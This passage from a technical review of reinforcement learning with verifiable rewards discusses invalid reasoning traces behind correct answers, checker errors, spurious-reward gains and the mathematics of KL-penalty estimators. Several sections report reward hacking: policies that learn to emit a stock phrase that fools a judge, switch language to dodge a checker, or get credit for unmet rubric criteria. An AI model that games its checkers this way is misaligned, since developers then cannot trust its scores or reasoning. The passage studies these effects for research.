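Guo and colleagues also developed a method that improves existing questions. Over seven rounds, a language model writes new distractors, and a new one replaces the weakest if the policy chooses it more often. On medical exam questions, this lowered the rate of right answers reached through flawed reasoning from 0.260 to 0.110. It also raised average accuracy on five medical tests by 1.7 and 2.5 points over training on the original questions. However, for 222 of 5,000 questions, at least one proposed distractor was itself correct, such as "thiamine" where the answer was "vitamin B1".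 An additional check caught these distractors, which would otherwise have led training to penalize right answers.

Removing the options makes guessing even harder, but some questions make no sense without them. In the same medical tests, converting the questions to short answers gave lower average scores than improving the distractors.

### Invalid steps after training on valid traces

Invalid steps can also arise without outcome rewards. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) found them in models trained only on valid traces, with no reinforcement learning.

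The researchers used iGSM, a generator of grade-school word problems that records how the quantities in each problem depend on one another. A program can therefore check whether every step uses the right inputs, gets the arithmetic right and refers only to quantities already defined in the trace. They trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested it on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty.

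| Operations | Accuracy | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, 750 of the 2,376 correct answers followed an invalid trace. None of those traces contained an arithmetic error. Nearly half had a visible defect, usually text that the program could not parse. The others failed only when the program compared them with the problem, nearly always because a step used the wrong quantity. A reader who does not go back to the problem would miss these errors.

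Some of the 750 answers were probably luck. iGSM does all its arithmetic modulo 23, so there are only 23 possible answers, and a model that always answers 0 scores about 15%. But assuming nearly all valid traces led to the right answer, about 30% of the invalid ones did too, twice that baseline. In an RLVR run on such problems, all 750 would earn the same reward as solutions with valid traces.

Puduppully and colleagues then trained more models on damaged traces, which is different from swapping a finished model's trace at test time. In one version they scrambled the words at the beginning of each trace, and in another they paired each problem with a trace from an unrelated problem.

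| Training traces | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| From an unrelated problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

None of the models trained on damaged traces wrote a valid one. The model trained on unrelated traces still solved 82% of the familiar problems, but a model trained without traces solved slightly more, so the unrelated traces contributed nothing to the answers. Scrambled traces were also invalid but improved accuracy. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, accuracy on 15-operation problems was three times what it was without a trace. Step checking and swapping can therefore give opposite results for the same trace. These models are tiny and the problems artificial,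 so the percentages are weak evidence about large models, but the conditions were unusually favorable to valid reasoning.

### Mismatches that increase during RLVR

RLVR can also make it more common for a model's final answer to contradict its reasoning. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, with GRPO on questions with verifiable answers. A judge model extracted the conclusion of each trace and compared it with the final answer, on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. In one mismatch, the trace derives −11 but the final answer is 10.

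Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of questions with both a right answer and a consistent trace only rose from 47.3% to 47.4%. Almost the entire gain came from right answers with inconsistent traces, which rose from 1.7% of questions to 6.2%. The share of right answers with consistent traces peaked at 51.2% after 20 to 30 steps and then declined until training ended at step 140, a reversal that a developer tracking only accuracy would miss.

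The judge checks only whether the reasoning arrives at the final answer. A trace with an invalid derivation can therefore pass, so the true share of unsupported answers may be higher than 6.2%. A 3-billion-parameter version of the model had more mismatches between reasoning and answer than the 7-billion-parameter version, and the rate increased during training at both sizes.

### Errors in the checker

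So far the final answer has been right. A checker can also accept a wrong answer, which is a false positive, or reject a right one, which is a false negative. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such errors. If $\rho^+$ is the rate at which a checker accepts wrong answers and $\rho^-$ the rate at which it rejects right ones, the difference in expected reward between right and wrong answers is

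$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

An accurate checker has a $J$ of 1. At 0 the reward contains no information, and below 0 it favors wrong answers. The same formula applies to lucky guesses if the developer wants sound reasoning rather than just a right answer. A flawed trace that guesses among four options is then a false positive 25% of the time, so $J$ is 0.75.

According to Gupta and Joshi, how often a checker makes errors matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger them. Random errors mostly slow learning down. But when Egashira and colleagues made a checker accept any response containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. In another of their experiments, the checker rejected answers in English and the policy learned to answer in Chinese, so a faulty checker can directly cause language switching.

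Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. Language models used as checkers tend to accept wrong answers. In one comparison on MATH-500, a language model had 33.6% false positives and a rule-based checker had none. When a policy was trained with a judge that could be fooled by stock openings, 94% of its outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

Some persistent errors do not have such effects. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 programming tasks, without a KL penalty. Five runs used the original tests, about three per task, and five used about 105 generated tests per task. Each run lasted 400 steps. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded false positives and classified 47.57% as wrong programs; in the other cases, the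 disagreement came from the tests. Yet on new tasks the two groups differed by only 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75.

Wrong programs did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same ones. All 55 wrong programs in the largest category were different, so the policy had no single trick to learn. Zhang limits the conclusion to models of this size and runs of this length.

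### Gains from random and wrong rewards

If the reward contains no information about correctness, the average update should be zero. Shao and colleagues (2025) found that scores could rise anyway. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding wrong answers also raised the scores of Qwen2.5-Math models. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse.

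Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to habits the model already had, which clipping strengthens. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.2, the upper limit for a token with a probability of 0.9 is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping restricts only decreases, at 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.01 is limited in both directions, at 0.012 and 0.008. Random rewards can therefore push the policy towards what it already does most often. In Qwen2.5-Math, this was reasoning in the style of program code, which tends to give right answers.

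*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account. It argues that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a learning signal and that, under random rewards, clipping mainly changes the policy's entropy. It also reports gains in models outside the Qwen family.

Contamination is another explanation. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore tested the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Accuracy improved steadily with correct rewards, changed little or erratically with random ones, and collapsed with inverted ones. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the layers of Qwen2.5-Math and attributes the gains to shortcuts that retrieve memorized answers.

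*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports results that contamination does not easily explain. The training prompts contained an instruction to solve a math problem, followed by random tokens instead of a problem, and a coin toss decided each reward. After 500 steps, the accuracy of an OLMo-2 checkpoint on held-out problems had risen from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different without the instruction. The paper concludes that the model already had the ability and that training made it usable. Prior habits and memorized answers could both contribute, and how much each does depends on the model and the test.

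A higher score after RLVR does not show that the reward taught the model to reason better. Developers can measure how much of the gain is independent of correctness by repeating the training with random rewards, and they can rule out recall by testing the model on problems written after its training data was collected. If the model does recall an answer, it may not be using its reasoning trace, which developers can check by cutting the trace short and seeing whether the answer changes.

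### Rewarding the reasoning itself

The obvious remedy is to reward valid steps. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with a reward for the share of steps that matched the calculations in the reference solution. They used GPT-4o to help analyze the errors in the traces.

| Reward | Accuracy on 1,319 questions | Valid traces among 45 |
|---|---|---|
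| Final answer only | 53.75% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.73% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.10% | 60% |

According to the abstract, rewarding only steps made the traces more valid, but the paper's own figures show that it made them less valid. These traces were long and often contradicted themselves. Each calculation earned reward separately, so writing more of them increased the total, despite a penalty for excessive length. Adding a small weight for the final answer seems to have fixed this. However, with 45 traces per reward, the gap between 40% and 22% is only about two standard errors.

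This method needs a reference solution with the steps written out, and it can reject a valid solution that takes another route. A learned step grader avoids both problems but can be a target for reward hacking. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, 43% of the reward a policy had gained from such a grader disappeared when researchers rephrased the policy's responses, so the grader had partly rewarded style.

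A rubric lists the criteria a judge model should check. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses a separate rubric for each problem and reports 71% fewer "miracle steps", in which a trace jumps to the right answer without deriving it. But the judge can misapply a rubric, and the rubric can omit something important. Gupta and Joshi reported that, with a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the response did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge prevented that growth, but judges without the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

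Jia and colleagues compared three such rewards, each added to the reward for the answer. In the first, a learned grader scored every step. In the second, a judge with a general rubric scored each response separately. In the third, the judge ranked all the correct responses to a question together.

| Training | Accuracy | Right answer and consistent trace | Right answer with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
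| Answer reward only | 53.6% | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| With step grader | 49.1% | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| With separate scores | 53.8% | 52.3% | 1.5% |
| With ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% | 1.2% |

Ranking did best on both mismatches and accuracy. The step grader limited mismatches but eliminated almost all of the gain in accuracy. Jia and colleagues suggest that the policy's responses had become too different from the text the grader was trained on.

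Suppose that four of eight rollouts are correct, and the judge ranks these four with A first, B and C tied, and D last. Each correct response scores one point for every correct response ranked below it and half a point for each tie. Dividing by the three comparisons gives scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Training subtracts their mean of 0.5 and adds the result to the reward of 1 for a correct answer. The totals are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, while the four wrong responses get 0. After GRPO's normalisation, A has an advantage of +1.79, B and C have +0.89, the wrong responses have −0.89, and D has 0 despite being correct. If all eight rollouts are correct, ranking can still separate them, whereas a reward for the answer alone would give them all an advantage of 0.

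Ranking only compares responses with one another, so if all the correct traces are flawed, the least flawed one still ranks highest. If only one rollout is correct, it has no other correct rollout to be ranked against, so it keeps its full advantage of +2.65 even if it was a guess. This happens mostly on hard questions, where sound traces are rare. A developer could have a judge check single correct rollouts separately, or leave those questions out until the policy solves them more often.

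### Why closeness to the reference model does not make steps valid

A KL penalty compares the policy's probabilities with the reference model's and does not check whether one step follows from another. If the reference model often writes invalid steps, the policy can write them too with little penalty.

The penalty can even favor flawed traces. In the four-option example, suppose the reference model writes 30% sound traces, 17.5% flawed traces with a lucky answer, and 52.5% flawed traces with a wrong answer. As in the discussion of *RL's Razor*, the closest policy that always earns the reward keeps all the successful responses in their original proportions. Its divergence from the reference model is $-\ln 0.475$, or 0.74 nats, and 37% of its traces are flawed. A policy that keeps only the sound traces earns the same reward, but its divergence is $-\ln 0.30$, or 1.20 nats. With a $\beta$ of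 0.001, the penalties differ by less than 0.0005, but the policy with the flawed traces has the lower penalty.

A reference model that reasons well is a better anchor, but only on problems where it does so. Puduppully and colleagues' model wrote almost perfect traces at 15 operations and many invalid ones at 23. Jia and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01, ten times the value for R1-Zero, and mismatches still increased. They did not run a comparison without the penalty, so it may have slowed the increase. (Whether the penalty affects what a trace discloses is a separate matter, for the section on setting it.)

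## What a KL penalty does and how to compute it

Among responses with the same reward, a KL penalty favors the relative probabilities they have under the reference model. The match is exact only for a policy that reaches the optimum of the objective. Trained models get part of the way there, and common training code applies a different penalty from the one in the formula.

### The best policy under the penalty

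Let $R(y)$ be the reward of a response $y$ to a fixed prompt. (The letter $r$ stands for a ratio of probabilities further on.) For this prompt, the regularised objective from the first section is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[R(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Because $R(y)$ equals $\beta \log \exp(R(y)/\beta)$, both terms fit into one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(R(y)/\beta)}$$

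The denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum $Z$ gives a proper distribution,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(R(y)/\beta)$$

and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only at $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

If a correct response earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct response by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. If the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the optimal policy solves it 2% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.8% of the time at $\beta = 0.05$. A small penalty therefore does not rule out new abilities, although the policy may never sample the rare success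 that training would need to reinforce.

### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as a Bayesian update, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result. The reference model supplies the prior, and $\exp(R(y)/\beta)$ takes the place of the likelihood.

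A likelihood cannot exceed 1, so the derivation assumes that rewards are never positive. Subtracting 1 from every reward satisfies this assumption without changing the optimum. A correct response then has a likelihood of 1 and a wrong one a likelihood of $e^{-1/\beta}$, which is 37% at $\beta = 1$ and 0.005% at $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy becomes the reference model conditioned on a correct answer, which is the closest successful policy described in the discussion of *RL's Razor*.

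The Bayesian view separates the target distribution from the method of reaching it, such as training or rejection sampling. An auditor can use rejection sampling, which draws responses from the reference model and discards the unacceptable ones, to find out what the objective would have produced at a small $\beta$. The rate of language switching in the reference model's correct responses is then the rate at the optimum. If the trained model's rate is much higher, the excess must come from something other than the objective, such as noise or the limits on what training can change. This check is practical only for problems that the reference model solves fairly often.

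Korbak and colleagues also explain that developers need the penalty because, without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. They cite losses of fluency and diversity in translation, summarization and other tasks, and conclude that the penalty contributes more to the method's success than reward maximization does.

RLVR fits this argument less well. Thousands of responses to one prompt can share the top reward, so any mix of them is optimal without a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues' model also forgot little without one. But common correct responses still gain probability faster than rare ones, so the mix narrows during training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this narrowing to the expected-reward objective and argues that a KL term only opposes it and needs careful tuning. The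 paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability. The KL term is then needed only to control how close the policy stays to the reference model.

### Wording that earns nothing

For any two responses, the optimum gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \exp\left(\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1. Suppose two correct solutions differ only in one connective, and the reference model writes the version with "so" 60 times as often as the version with 所以. The optimal policy keeps this 60 to 1 ratio at every positive $\beta$. Training should therefore not make a wording more common if it doesn't increase the reward.

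The size of $\beta$ still determines how strongly the penalty corrects wording that has spread by chance. If switching language has no effect on success, but noise has raised the share of responses with a switch from 2% to 10%, the log-odds of a switch have risen by 1.7. The penalty then pulls the share down as strongly as a success gap of $1.7\beta$ in favor of one-language responses would, which is 17 percentage points at $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.17 points at R1-Zero's 0.001. In an earlier example, a gap of 10 points took about 2,400 visits to stand out from the random part of the updates, so a pull equivalent to 0.17 points would hardly be noticeable.

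### When switching helps a little

Now suppose that switching does help. The reference model switches language in 2% of its responses, and these succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. How often the optimal policy switches depends on what else training can change.

In the first case, training can change only how often the model switches. Everything else about the responses stays as it was, so the policy chooses between two groups with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. The odds of a switch become

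$$\frac{0.02}{0.98} \times \exp\left(\frac{0.1}{\beta}\right)$$

In the second case, training can change the probability of each individual response. It multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, whether or not the response switches language. When $\beta$ is small, almost all responses after training are correct, and the share of these that switch is $0.02 \times 0.6 / (0.02 \times 0.6 + 0.98 \times 0.5) = 0.012 / 0.502$, or about 2.4%.

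| $\beta$ | Switching if only its frequency can change | Switching if every response can change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3% | 2.4% |
| 0.04 | 19.9% | 2.4% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 2.4% |

When the policy can change only how often it switches languages, switching more is the only way to earn more reward, so it switches as much as the penalty allows. At $\beta = 0.01$, its accuracy rises to 60% with a divergence of 3.9 nats from the reference model. The policy that can reweight every response reaches almost 100% accuracy with a divergence of only 0.7 nats. It keeps the successful half of the one-language responses, so it has little to gain from switching.

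Real training falls between these cases. Korbak and colleagues note that a model with limited parameters may be unable to represent the optimal distribution. To reach 2.4%, the model would have to favor, at every token, the continuations that lead to a right answer, which amounts to solving all the problems. Switching more often is much easier to learn, because the same change works on many prompts. But training also makes the model better at solving problems in both languages, which can shrink the advantage of switching.

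One formula covers the whole range. Let $R_s$ and $R_o$ be the success rates of responses with and without a switch after training. Let $K_s$ and $K_o$ be the policy's divergences from the reference model within each group. At the best frequency, the odds of a switch have changed by the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{R_s - R_o}{\beta} - (K_s - K_o)\right)$$

If training raises the success rates to 97% and 95%, and the divergence within each group is equal, the best share of switching at $\beta = 0.01$ is 13%. If both groups always succeed, they differ only in their divergences, $-\ln 0.6$ and $-\ln 0.5$. This difference gives a factor of 1.2, so the best share is again 2.4%.

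The effect of the success gap depends on its ratio to $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.001$, a gap of one percentage point has the same effect as a gap of ten points with $\beta = 0.01$. A KL penalty with $\beta = 0.001$ therefore does little against a language switch that helps even slightly, unless the model soon learns to do as well without it.

### Estimating the divergence from sampled tokens

A trainer has to estimate the divergence from the rollouts, because an exact value would require a sum over every possible response. For a sampled token $a$ after the text $s$, let

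$$r = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}$$

A ratio below 1 means that the policy uses the token more than the reference model does. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators:

$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r$$

The average of $k_1$ over the policy's samples is the divergence by definition, but individual values can be negative. If the policy uses a token ten times as often as the reference model ($r = 0.1$), $k_1$ is 2.30 and $k_3$ is 1.40. If the policy uses it a tenth as often ($r = 10$), $k_1$ is −2.30 and $k_3$ is 6.70.

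The extra term in $k_3$, $r - 1$, averages zero because $\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, r$ is the sum of the reference probabilities, which is 1. So $k_3$ has the same average as $k_1$. $k_3$ is also never negative, because the logarithm of $r$ never exceeds $r - 1$.

In the three-token example from the first section, the policy's probabilities moved from 60%, 39% and 1% to 50%, 30% and 20%, which gives a KL(policy ‖ reference) of 0.43.

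| Sampled token | $r$ | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 1.20 | −0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| therefore | 1.30 | −0.26 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 所以 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 4.49 | 2.05 |
| Average over samples | | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Standard deviation | | 1.28 | 1.79 | 0.81 |

Here $k_2$ more than doubles the true value. It is much more accurate when the distributions are close. In Schulman's test with two bell curves and a true divergence of 0.005, $k_2$ was off by 0.2%. The standard deviations of $k_2$ and $k_3$ were both 1.42 times the true value, compared with 20 times for $k_1$. With a true divergence of 0.5, $k_2$ was off by 25%, while $k_3$ remained unbiased and had the smallest standard deviation. Schulman concluded that $k_3$ appears to be strictly better.

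Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, dispute that this holds in general, because $k_3$ can have infinite variance when the reference model often writes text that the policy almost never writes. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a Rao–Blackwellised estimator as another way to reduce the noise of $k_1$. Such estimators replace part of the sampling with an exact average, for example over all possible next tokens.

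$k_3$ is usually a good choice for monitoring if the tokens are sampled correctly. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the estimate is unbiased only if the tokens come from the distribution that supplies the policy's probabilities. In the three-token example, sampling from the reference model would give an average $k_3$ of 0.05, which matches neither of the true divergences, 0.43 and 0.18. The estimate is also biased if a trainer samples at a high temperature or with top-p and then scores the tokens with the policy's unmodified probabilities.

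### What each estimator does to the gradient

A good estimate of the divergence does not guarantee a good gradient. A trainer can subtract the estimate from the reward, treating it as a fixed number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it at the sampled tokens. The average estimate depends on the policy in two ways, because a change in the parameters alters both the estimate for each token and how often the policy samples it. For a single token, the product rule gives

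$$\nabla \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k\, \nabla \log \pi]$$

Placing the estimator in the loss supplies only the first term, and placing it in the reward supplies only the second.

For $k_1$, the first term vanishes. The reference model does not depend on the policy's parameters, so $\nabla k_1 = \nabla \log \pi$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla \log \pi] = \sum_a \pi(a)\frac{\nabla \pi(a)}{\pi(a)} = \nabla \sum_a \pi(a) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

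With $k_1$ in the loss, the average gradient is therefore zero. The gradient doesn't depend on the reference model, so the term adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference. It lowers every token's advantage by the same amount, $\beta$, which changes nothing on average. If $k_1$ is in the reward instead, the second term is the whole gradient of KL(policy ‖ reference).

When $k_2$ is used in the loss, the chain rule gives $\nabla k_2 = -\log r\, \nabla \log \pi$. Liu and colleagues point out that this equals the gradient from using $k_1$ in the reward when the policy trains on its own fresh samples.

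For $k_3$ in the loss, $\nabla r = -r\, \nabla \log \pi$, so $\nabla k_3 = (1 - r)\nabla \log \pi$. The 1 contributes nothing on average. What remains is

$$-\sum_a \pi(a)\, \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi(a)}\, \nabla \log \pi(a) = -\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a) = \nabla D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

Using $k_3$ as a loss term gives the gradient of KL(reference ‖ policy) rather than KL(policy ‖ reference). GRPO uses $k_3$ this way, so the penalty on R1-Zero had this gradient.

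In each case the penalty adds $-\beta$ times a coefficient to a sampled token's advantage, so a positive coefficient makes the token less probable and a negative one more probable.

| $r$ | $k_1$ in reward or $k_2$ in loss | $k_3$ in loss | $k_1$ in loss | $k_3$ in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 1.00 | 1 | 8.21 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | −2.30 | −9.00 | 1 | 6.70 |

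With $k_3$ in the loss, the coefficient for an overused token is $1 - r$, so the penalty's pull on that token never exceeds $\beta$, whereas with $k_1$ in the reward the pull keeps growing with the log-ratio. The average effect of $k_3$ in the loss on a token's logit is $-\beta$ times the difference between the policy's probability and the reference model's. If the probability of a stray Korean fragment has risen from one in a million to 1%, $k_1$ in the reward pulls it back about nine times as hard as $k_3$ in the loss.

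The last column of the table shows a worse fault with putting $k_3$ in the reward. The coefficient is positive even when the policy already underuses a token, so sampling that token makes it still rarer, which increases its $k_3$ the next time. The trainer in effect penalizes KL(policy ‖ reference) and rewards KL(reference ‖ policy), whose gradients almost cancel near the reference model. Using $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss removes the fault, because the coefficients add up to $-\log r$.

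### The optimum that GRPO's penalty aims at

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that $k_3$ in the loss leads to a different optimal policy. For a single choice, it is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - R(y)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Only the reward and the reference probability appear here, so responses with equal reward keep their relative frequencies under this penalty as well.

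The outcome can be very different for a switch that helps. In the 2% example, suppose the model can change only how often it switches, and the switch is a single choice at one position.

| $\beta$ | Switching with $k_1$ in the reward | Switching with $k_3$ in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3% | 14.1% |
| 0.04 | 19.9% | 61.3% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 90.2% |

At the two larger values, $k_3$ in the loss allows about three times as much switching, because it only weakly penalizes a rare behavior for becoming common. At 0.01, it allows less switching, because KL(reference ‖ policy) grows without limit as the policy stops writing the one-language responses that the reference model writes 98% of the time. About a tenth of those responses therefore remain.

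Another difference is that GRPO normalises the rewards, dividing them by their standard deviation within the group, but doesn't normalise the KL loss. If the policy answers a prompt correctly 99% of the time, this division makes the reward count about ten times as much in a large group, so a $\beta$ of 0.01 acts like 0.001.

If the KL penalty is part of the reward, the trainer normalises the penalty and the task reward together, so their balance stays the same. However, when every rollout in a group is correct, the task reward is the same for all of them, and normalising within the group gives the penalty full strength whatever the value of $\beta$. The same happens with a small language bonus.

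### From single tokens to whole responses

The divergence between whole responses is the expected sum of the token-level divergences. Training code usually computes a loss at each token and adds up the losses. Tang and Munos point out that this gives only part of the gradient, since a token also affects which text follows and how far the policy diverges there. For example, if the word "alternatively" often leads the policy into a passage that the reference model would hardly ever write, a token-level loss penalizes the words of the passage but not the "alternatively" that led to it.

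To include that effect, Tang and Munos multiply the gradient at each token by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\sum_{s=t}^{T} -\log r_s\right)\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Log-ratios from before token $t$ contribute only noise, so they can be left out. The formula corresponds to putting $k_1$ in the reward, where each token is penalized for its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens. With $k_3$ in token-level losses, the text before each token still comes from the policy instead of the reference model, so the total gradient does not match that of any divergence between whole responses.

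Because the penalty is summed over tokens, its size depends on the kind of language switching. Once a response has switched to Chinese, the reference model would probably continue in Chinese too, so the later tokens have ratios near 1 and add little. If a policy makes one such switch ten times as often as the reference model, the switch adds about 2.3 nats, whether the policy then writes one Chinese sentence or fifty. Sixteen separate insertions, each ten times as frequent as in the reference model, would add about 37 nats. The penalty on a response that moves entirely into another language can therefore be small, even though a user may find that response the hardest to read.

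### How the placements perform in training

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in the MATH dataset, with $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. For each prompt, they sampled five fresh rollouts from the current policy.

| Estimator and position | What the average gradient reduces | Training |
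|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in reward | KL(policy ‖ reference) | Stable |
| $k_3$ in loss | KL(reference ‖ policy), token by token | Stable |
| $k_1$ in loss | Nothing | Unstable |
| $k_3$ in reward | KL(policy ‖ reference) minus the other direction | Collapsed |

With $k_3$ in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every $\beta$. With $k_1$ in the loss, some Qwen runs were stable and performed much like runs without a penalty, as expected from a term whose gradient averages zero. The Llama model was unstable at three of the four values of $\beta$, which Shah and colleagues attribute to the noise that the term adds.

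Of the two stable options, $k_1$ in the reward gave both models higher scores in mathematics and science. At $\beta = 0.05$, the Qwen model's scores were 6.2% higher in relative terms on two mathematics tests and 19.1% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were outside the training domain. Llama gained more in mathematics (15.9%) than in the sciences (3.7%), so only the Qwen results support the idea that the correct gradient helps most outside the training domain.

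In a shorter comparison on Qwen at $\beta = 0.1$, the researchers also tried adding each estimator to both the reward and the loss, which gives the correct gradient. All the versions with a correct gradient performed better than adding $k_3$ to the loss alone. Of these, adding $k_3$ to both performed best outside mathematics.

This is good evidence that the gradient matters, but not that $k_1$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model in every sense. KL(reference ‖ policy) stayed lower with $k_3$ in the loss, as expected, because $k_3$ in the loss minimises it. The policy's entropy was lower with $k_1$ in the reward. Shah and colleagues say that neither measurement explains the gap in performance. The same $\beta$ also restrains the policy by different amounts in the two versions, so tuning $\beta$ separately for each would make the comparison fairer. Higher values of $\beta$ lowered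 performance in both. On a task that involved predicting the inputs and outputs of code, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did best with no penalty.

Liu and colleagues also tested $k_2$, which Shah and colleagues left out. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on about 7,300 mathematics problems, using a high $\beta$ of 0.5. With $k_1$ in the loss, the training curves were nearly indistinguishable from those without a penalty, so the extra noise did no visible harm in this case. Both $k_2$ and $k_3$ in the loss restrained the policy and lowered its reward. The run with $k_2$ stayed closer to the reference model and had steadier rewards, steadier response lengths and slightly higher entropy. This fits the table of coefficients, where $k_3$ pulls less on overused tokens. A developer whose code only supports a KL term in the loss can therefore get the intended penalty by replacing $k_3$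 with $k_2$.

Neither study measured language switching or the readability of the traces. The mathematics suggests that using $k_1$ in the reward or $k_2$ in the loss should better keep rare foreign words from becoming common, but these experiments did not test this directly.

### Rollouts from an older policy

The equivalences above assume that the rollouts come from the current policy. Large training runs often generate rollouts and update the model at the same time, so the rollouts come from a slightly older version. In that case, none of the four placements gives the correct gradient for whole responses.

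Liu and colleagues recommend weighting the KL term by the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy sampled it. If the penalty is in the reward, PPO's update already applies this weight, along with clipping. Implementations that put the penalty in the loss commonly omit the weight.

Shah and colleagues tested the four placements with delayed rollouts and a $\beta$ of 0.005. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at three levels of delay on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number with arithmetic. Training was stable with either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss, but unstable with the other two placements and without a penalty. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH, and $k_1$ in the reward again scored higher than $k_3$ in the loss. A small penalty can therefore be worth having for stability alone when rollouts are delayed, even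 if it is too weak to control the wording.

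## Setting, resetting or omitting the KL penalty

Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of one in a million, and the policy now writes it half the time. If the other tokens keep their relative frequencies, the divergence at that position is

$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.000001} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.999999} \approx 6.56 - 0.35 = 6.21 \text{ nats}$$

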